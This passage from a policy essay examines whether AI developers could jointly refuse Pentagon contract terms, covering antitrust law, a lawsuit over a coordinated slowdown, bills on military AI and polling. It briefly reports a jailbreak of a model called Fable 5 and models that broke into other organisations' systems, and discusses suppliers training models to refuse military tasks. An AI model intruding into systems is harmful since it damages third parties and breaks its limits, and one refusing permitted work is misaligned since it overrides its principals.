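| Joint letters, lawsuits and amicus briefs | Safe | Petitioning is protected |
| Telling rivals what the government demanded | Mostly safe | Depends on what else they share |
| A shared procedure | Mostly safe | Each company still decides for itself |
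| Agreed red lines | Doubtful | Competitors jointly withhold something a customer wants |
| A pledge not to replace | Dangerous | Resembles dividing up customers |
| A common legal fund | Mostly safe | Supports a lawsuit |
| Compensation for lost revenue | Dangerous if it rewards refusal | Pays a competitor not to sell |

Altman could lawfully say in public that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, and could have added that OpenAI would refuse the contract. It would have been riskier to say that OpenAI would refuse if Google did, because that is an offer to act together. The FTC has treated such offers as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a public call with analysts to set out its terms for ending a price war. Companies in an assurance game most need to exchange conditional promises,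 so antitrust law gets in the way of the simplest solution to their problem.

Disclosure is safer if it is public and limited to what the government did. A company that publishes an official's letter warns everyone equally. If two suppliers privately compare their prices or their next offers to the Pentagon, the information could help them rig a bid. Singh, who criticised Anthropic's Glasswing programme on antitrust grounds, noted the Justice Department's view that exchanging information can be illegal even without explicit price fixing.

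Companies may be more cautious than the law requires. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation, in which Chinese labs train models on the outputs of American ones. He blamed antitrust concerns, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The companies held back even though Washington wants them to stop distillation, so their lawyers would probably be at least as nervous about a meeting on how to answer the Pentagon.

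If rival companies agree to require that every government demand be in writing and cite the law behind it, they limit competition very little. A shared waiting period before any company answers is somewhat riskier because it affects when the government can buy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define any joint work narrowly and keep their decisions independent. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a narrow agreement of this kind, a binding contract to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data.

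For shared red lines, a standard is easier to defend than a joint refusal. A body such as the planned Standards Authority could publish a test of whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, and each developer could then decide whether to sell a model that failed. If the members also promised not to sell, their position would be much closer to that of the Indiana dentists. Companies can legally have identical red lines if each adopts them for its own reasons and would keep them even if its rivals didn't.

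An agreement to give in together could also be illegal. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Clubic reported that Roger Alford, a former antitrust division official, warned that AI companies could face similar accusations of manipulating quality if they agreed to hold back safety measures. Four developers would take that risk if they privately settled on "any lawful use" terms and agreed that none would offer stronger safeguards.

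A pledge not to replace a rival is the legally riskiest form of agreement, because each company promises not to pursue a rival's former customer. Prosecutors treat such promises as market allocation, which is automatically illegal. The developers could argue that they wanted to protect a rival from retaliation, not to raise prices, and no court has ruled on a case quite like that. But the letter to the 40 law firms is an unhelpful precedent for them. A developer can safely announce that it won't bid for work a rival lost to retaliation, as long as it hasn't arranged this with anyone.

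Starting in 1958, several large American airlines agreed to share losses from strikes. When a strike grounded one of them, the others would give it the extra revenue they earned from its passengers, minus their costs. This compensated the grounded airline and removed its competitors' profit, as an AI industry fund would try to do. But the airlines had approval from the federal board that regulated them, and Congress ended the scheme in 1978. The oil companies also had a letter from the Justice Department when they shared their Libyan losses. Without official approval, AI developers could more safely pay for a rival's lawyers than for its lost contracts.

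### The lawsuit over the September slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent every paid subscriber in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, and that subscribers would get worse models for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

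The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, in which staff from several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, to suggest that no company would have slowed down without assurances from the others. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The engineers lost in 1978 for much the same reason. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

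The companies have good answers. Praising an essay doesn't commit a company to a plan, and much of the essay was a call for government action, which *Noerr* protects. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. In another case, Judge Rita Lin of the same court dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers would have to show which better model they missed. Legal 500's survey of 8 November describes the complaint but mentions no ruling.

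If the case survives a motion to dismiss, lawyers will probably advise chief executives to stop answering each other's proposals in public. That would make any common response harder, even a lawful one. If the judge dismisses the case because public endorsements aren't an agreement, companies will be freer to announce their positions at the same time.

### Officials resist an exemption

Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver met resistance in Washington. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give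 such powerful companies an exemption.

Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few companies already dominate frontier AI and an agreement to slow down could protect those companies' lead as well as the public. Critics from the other party mostly agreed that no exemption was necessary. Mondaq reported that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, also thinks the existing routes allow more cooperation than the debate suggests.

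The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the department was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

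The department has not announced an antitrust investigation of the slowdown. In April its acting antitrust chief called cooperation among AI companies "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The uncertainty has grown since late 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They have asked for comments on a replacement.

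### A bill that protects other kinds of cooperation

Two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. It is not yet law. Just Security's article, whose authors advised the sponsors and support the bill, lists six risks that competitors could work on together:

- theft or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including through distillation
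- help with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- large reductions in people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of them or that one of the four countries directs

Companies could share information, help each other and coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. Companies would also need internal controls to stop people using the shared information for other purposes. Before any coordinated delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law or was likely to make the risk worse.

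The bill would give almost no protection to a joint refusal of government terms. None of the six risks concerns what a customer may do with a model, and mass surveillance by the US government isn't among them. A developer might argue that a fully autonomous weapon reduces people's ability to oversee AI, but the bill protects delays in development or release, and refusing one customer while serving everyone else is hard to describe as a delay.

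In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, it could let developers safely compare evidence about a jailbreak and help each other fix it, because the jailbreak might help someone make a cyber weapon. They still couldn't agree to withdraw their own models in protest, since protest isn't a permitted purpose.

### When the customer is also the enforcer

A company unsure whether a joint plan is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter like the one the oil companies received. Singh pointed out that the department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Just Security says the process often takes months. Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth, and the officials reading its request would have worked for the same president as Hegseth.

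Even friendly officials can't fully protect companies from antitrust claims. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that the government had known about and encouraged their plan to support petrol prices. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September could face private lawsuits over any standards they set together, even though Trump signed it too. The Defense Production Act has long offered an antitrust defence, but only for industry agreements that the government sponsors.

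A joint refusal would give a hostile administration new ways to take the companies to court. The Justice Department could prosecute them, and the government could sue them for three times what the refusal cost it as a buyer. Ordinary subscribers would struggle to show that they lost money when developers turned down a Pentagon contract, so the decision to sue would rest mostly with the government that had made the threat.

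The enforcers are also close to the White House. Woodward took direct control of the antitrust division without formally announcing it or consulting the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Ferguson sits on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. In October his agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about possible harm to consumers after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents justify an investigation, and there is no evidence linking it to the Pentagon dispute, but a company under investigation has another reason not to annoy the government.

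Woodward has defended political control of antitrust enforcement, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders to simply defer to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). Voters can hold a president responsible for enforcement more easily than they can a career lawyer. Judges would still decide whether the companies had broken the law, and they could reject a weak case. But courts generally dismiss a claim of retaliatory prosecution if officials had good grounds for the charges, and a written agreement to refuse the Pentagon would give officials those grounds.

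## Should companies be able to refuse an elected government together?

Even if antitrust law allowed developers to refuse a government together, doing so could be undemocratic, because voters can't remove the chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI as they can a president. People who followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave four main answers about who should set limits on military AI: the developers jointly, the elected government, each developer for itself, or Congress and the courts.

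### Stand together

If only one of four developers keeps a red line against mass surveillance, the government can still use the other three developers' systems for it. People who think mass surveillance is wrong want to prevent it, and only a joint refusal could do that.

Just Security also argued that a safety commitment is only a marketing slogan if it collapses as soon as a powerful enough customer objects. Rivals that took Anthropic's place would show every other large customer that pressure works. They could also share the blame for any harm, as Facebook did for years over its part in the ethnic cleansing in Myanmar.

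Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI eventually signed the staff letter urging a joint refusal, according to Fortune (2026). Their request was fairly narrow, because the companies could refuse the two uses and still work with the military. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, went further and resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. She objected to domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorisation.

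### Leave it to the elected government

Emil Michael said in February that a company setting policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" was "not democratic". He accepted that military AI needs guardrails but wanted them "tuned for military applications", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

Michael also had practical reasons. Fine Day Radio reported two examples he gave on a podcast. In one, a Chinese hypersonic missile is approaching and a human operator may be unable to pick out the target by eye. In the other, a laser shoots down drones by itself to protect soldiers asleep on their base. Both weapons are defensive, and a delay could kill people. Michael wanted "a reliable, steady partner" for such work (Gairola, 2026).

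Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, thinks the alternative to government control is a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). His best argument is that somebody has to decide what a contract's terms mean, and that it should be someone voters can remove. For example, if a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, it is unclear whether they could be used to protect a ship taking part in an attack.

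The technology analyst Ben Thompson quoted that argument with approval in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, then made a harsher one. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if AI is that powerful, no government could let a private company control it and dictate terms to the military. He shared the worry about surveillance but wanted new laws to deal with it, because he thought letting an unelected executive decide would lead to something even more despotic.

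### Let each company choose

Jensen Huang thought both the Pentagon and Anthropic had "reasonable perspectives". In TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says conflict between Pentagon and Anthropic*, he said the Pentagon may decide how to use what it buys, and Anthropic may decide how its models are used. Timothy Lee argued in Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* that if a government dislikes a supplier's rules, it should cancel the contract and buy from someone else.

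Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, took a view closer to the Pentagon's. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, he agreed that Amodei "does not get to decide when autonomous lethal weapons are ready". He thought the department could reasonably reject usage limits, and objected only to its punishment of Anthropic. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, also discussed a First Amendment argument for letting labs choose their models' values in The Frontier's *Anthropic, State, and Utopia with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan*.

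When companies decide separately, one company's mistake does limited damage. If Anthropic is too strict, the military can use OpenAI's models, and if OpenAI is too lax, its users can move to Claude, as many did in March. But separate decisions do more to let companies follow their consciences than to protect citizens, because the surveillance goes ahead with any supplier willing to support it.

Huang, Lee and Ball were defending one company's freedom, not writing about joint refusals. Still, Lee's solution works only if the government can find another supplier, which a joint refusal is meant to prevent.

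### Make Congress decide

Duffy wrote that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the legal boundaries for AI in war and surveillance. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, agreed. He argued in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that "the moral fortitude of a single CEO" should not determine whether AI should pick bombing targets.

Abiri's example was the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January to describe how Claude should behave. He admired its seriousness but pointed out that publishing a document doesn't give Anthropic democratic authority. In 2023 the company had asked about a thousand Americans to suggest principles for an AI model, and their principles overlapped with its own by only about half. The participants weren't elected either, but the experiment shows that a thoughtful company can't assume the public shares its priorities.

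OpenAI has moved towards this view. In July it wrote that the role of companies like itself is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

People on every side want Congress to make the final decision. Michael appealed to laws Congress has already passed, and Thompson asked for new ones. The OpenAI and Google scientists who supported Anthropic in court accepted that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", as Protect Democracy quoted them. Amodei told CBS News that the law had not "caught up" and that "for right now" the companies see the technology first-hand, according to Pirate Wires. So they mostly disagree about who should decide until Congress does. Amodei's knowledge of the technology is a good reason for Congress to listen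 to him, but a weaker reason for him to make the decision himself.

### Does "lawful" protect people well enough?

Michael said that the United States already has a "robust set of laws about surveillance", passed democratically, and that the Pentagon has had rules on autonomous weapons for years. The blog Birchtree answered that Congress has passed no law on military AI and none that defines a fully autonomous weapon, so the demand to Anthropic rested on executive power alone. Gruber (2026) likewise thought that Congress was missing from the dispute.

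Congress had never voted on the question, which weakens the claim that Anthropic was defying the people's representatives. But this doesn't show that Anthropic should decide instead. The president still has his existing powers over the armed forces when Congress hasn't legislated.

The executive can also change the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. On 5 June Trump told the department to rewrite it, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A supplier that accepted "any lawful use" terms in February because it trusted the directive can't know what the new version will allow.

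Secrecy is a separate problem. Just Security correctly argued that a company has no practical way to check whether the military is staying within the law once a model is inside classified systems. The company can't check whether the military is respecting a red line either. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), Adam Conner defended Anthropic's right to set terms, but he thought usage policies were unlikely to restrain a government and saw this as a reason to pass laws. A written red line is clearer than the word "lawful", but somebody independent with a security clearance still has to check what the military does.

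"Lawful" probably offers better protection against bad weapons than against surveillance. The military has strong reasons to reject a weapon that might fire on its own troops, and it can test weapons in ways no AI company can. (Its testing office may struggle, since Liang reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.) An agency has less reason to limit its own surveillance, and the people it watches may never find out. Even Thompson conceded that the NSA can be "aggressive and creative" in reading the law. He added that many supposed safeguards were just the effort surveillance used to take, which AI removes.

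### Refusing to sell and controlling use

Luckey thinks the government should decide even which customers a company serves. He cited Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, and warned that such decisions could give executives more power over foreign policy than the president. The government lost a supplier when Google withdrew, but it continued Maven and kept its policy. Abiri notes that in March 2026 Central Command was using Claude inside Palantir's Maven platform to identify targets in Iran.

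Controlling what a customer does after the sale is harder to defend. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a supplier can influence military decisions without meaning to. It can train a model to refuse certain tasks or change the model in an update. It can also withdraw the model after the military has built its work around it, and the possibility of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power. Wei and Shu propose a technical remedy in which the state would own the software that assigns tasks, keeps records and approves actions, and would treat every model as replaceable. This would protect the Pentagon from a supplier's veto without punishing anyone.

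In reply to Michael's podcast, Anthropic repeated that the department makes military decisions and that it had never objected to a particular operation. The company's two limits were also in the contract from the start, so the Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions it later called a veto.

That answers the charge of interference better than it answers Luckey's question about who interprets the contract's wording during a battle. A commander can't wait for a company to respond. The contract could let the military interpret its terms during an operation, leave any alleged breach to be settled afterwards, and allow the supplier to leave after a long notice period. The company would lose some control, but it had little control over deployed models anyway.

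A company can most easily justify a refusal when it declines to supply its product for a use at all, and does so before the customer depends on the product.

### When refusal becomes power over the state

If every developer refuses, the government has no replacement for the companies that Wei and Shu describe as replaceable parts. Supporters of a joint refusal can't promise companies this leverage and also reassure the public that the government can use another developer.

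They can answer that the government can still overrule a joint refusal. Congress could require developers to supply the military, or it could fund a government model. Democracies also accept some joint refusals, such as strikes. But American law forbids federal employees from striking, because lawmakers thought withholding work from the government was different from withholding it from a private employer.

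Compulsion may also work badly. Lee pointed out that the Pentagon might force Anthropic to train a new model but couldn't force it to train a good one. He expected the result to be months behind the best commercial models. If he is right, even a statute couldn't fully take away the power developers would have by acting together.

Thompson thought such a power would provoke the state, and that Anthropic could either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei. His prediction gives companies a good reason to be careful, because four developers refusing together would look much more like a rival power than one did. But it is a weak justification for the government's retaliation, since a strong state could use the same reasoning to crush a newspaper.

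How much power a joint response takes from the government depends on what the companies withhold. A joint protest against punishing a company would deny the government nothing, and shared red lines would deny it only the disputed uses. A pledge not to replace a punished company could also deny it uncontroversial work, but only after the government had punished someone.

Such a protest would also have the widest support. Thompson reported that the designation dismayed nearly everyone, including people who agreed with the Pentagon about vetoes. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, called the administration's conduct "sophomoric", according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). More than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, asked Congress to investigate.

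### Could the same norm block rules the public wants?

Developers that learned to resist the Pentagon together could use the same methods against a safety law. If Congress required a licence for the most dangerous models, every developer could stop serving federal agencies until Congress repealed the law. They would be exploiting the same scarcity that Just Security wanted them to use against Hegseth.

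Relying on companies' good intentions would be naive. Abiri points out that OpenAI spent two years insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised adverts in January 2026. Financial pressure may lead a company to adopt principles that save it money, as well as to drop expensive ones.

The norm could apply only to demands that no general law requires companies to meet, and the joint refusal would end once a legislature has decided the matter. Companies could still lobby against a bill or challenge a law in court, but they wouldn't disobey it together.

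Companies that refuse together might lobby to stop Congress from legislating, so that their own rules stay in force. To make that harder, each company could say in advance which law would replace its red line, and publicly support that law. OpenAI says it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses, but in late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses it meant.

Emergencies are more difficult. When officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, no general law required it to, but they could have been right about the danger. If developers resisted every informal request, they could delay the response to a real threat. They could instead comply immediately with a request to hold back a model and contest it afterwards, while refusing requests to remove a safeguard. A pause is fairly easy to undo, whereas removing a safeguard could allow surveillance, which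 harms people who have no part in the negotiation.

Even this rule has a gap, because a government can describe censorship as a safeguard. It might ask all developers to make their models refuse questions about a political scandal. Outsiders could tell a safety measure from a cover-up only if companies published such requests.

### When voters can't remove the government, or there are many governments

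Luckey's argument depends on the people's right to "elect and unelect" whoever makes these decisions. Where people lack that right, a company may obey to protect its staff or its business, but it has no democratic duty to defer to the government. A request from Chinese authorities did not make Yahoo's help in jailing Shi Tao legitimate.

Elected governments can also damage elections. A ruling party that could track its opponents' movements and contacts could intimidate them before the next vote. Mass surveillance therefore threatens the voters' power that Luckey's argument relies on, in a way that an anti-drone laser doesn't. This is probably the best democratic argument for holding firm on surveillance while deferring more on weapons. But executives could easily abuse it by claiming to protect democracy whenever they disliked a policy. It is safer for companies to publish a narrow limit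 in advance than to claim a general role in protecting democracy.

A company that defers to elected governments must still choose which one to obey when they disagree. In November, 128 countries discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. Nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding agreement, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. The countries agreed only to "elaborate" an accord by 2028, and it may not be binding.

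A developer can avoid some conflicts by selling on different terms in each country, but that doesn't help when one country uses a model against another country's people. Anthropic's surveillance limit covered only Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. A German whose messages end up in an American system can't vote against the president or Amodei. Abiri objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a model used in dozens of countries. If the American developers all adopted the same red lines, people abroad would have even fewer alternatives.

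### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters asked Americans about the dispute in February and March. The most detailed results are in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, which commissioned the poll from Morning Consult, and in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

| | Morning Consult for ITIF | Change Research |
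|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 February | 8–12 March |
| Sample | 1,976 adults | 1,541 registered voters |
| Main choice | Companies may restrict uses: 53%. They must give the military full access: 29% | Sided with Anthropic: 47%. With Hegseth: 31%. Not sure: 21% |
| Democrats | 58% for company limits | 78% Anthropic, 4% Hegseth |
| Republicans | 43% for company limits | 14% Anthropic, 62% Hegseth |

In both polls, more people supported Anthropic's side than opposed it, but respondents divided sharply by party when the question named Hegseth. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute. That poll also gave surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might ban, so some respondents may have supported those limits rather than a company's right to set them.

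Two advocacy groups published polls with similar results. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (Demand Progress, 2026) reported that 53% of voters thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reported that 75% of Americans wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. In the ITIF poll, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision, and support was identical among Democrats and Republicans.

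When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, only 14% of respondents chose AI companies, the same share as the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. People may therefore support the limits without trusting AI companies to set them. The published questions were also about one company's limits, so they can't show whether the public would accept all the developers refusing together.

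### Bills that would put limits into law

Several Democrats have proposed laws on military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of 17 March would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, according to her office (2026).

Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a more detailed bill on 2 June. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* explained that it would bar most fully autonomous weapons but allow semi-autonomous systems for missile defence. For the riskiest uses, senior officials would have to approve the system and notify Congress. No other senator had joined her when she announced the bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

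A third proposal, by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, has got furthest. The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, on 10 June, with the Republican majority's agreement. Liang describes its main requirements:

- Commanders must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
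- Operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and stop it.
- The system must record how it selected its targets.
- The Pentagon must test such systems in realistic conditions and keep a record of failures and near misses.
- AI may not decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

The draft would not have given Anthropic everything it wanted. It permits autonomous weapons that meet the conditions and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Congress has therefore come closest to agreement on weapons, where the military already had rules, and has done less about surveillance, where requiring uses to be "lawful" protects people least.

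The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. Its provisions on military AI would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive, leaving the details to the department. The Senate has been stuck since a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. Staff are negotiating a compromise, but both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

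Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. If the bill dies, Reed can try again, but he would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Democrats will have at least 255 of 435 House seats and 55 of 100 Senate seats, which is short of two-thirds in both. Anyone who wants Congress to limit the president's use of AI will probably need either his consent or many Republican votes.

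Democrats can investigate without the president's signature. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to examine the Pentagon's contracts with private companies. But a recent executive order requires contractors to tell the White House about any questions they get from Congress, according to Banner and Backbone.
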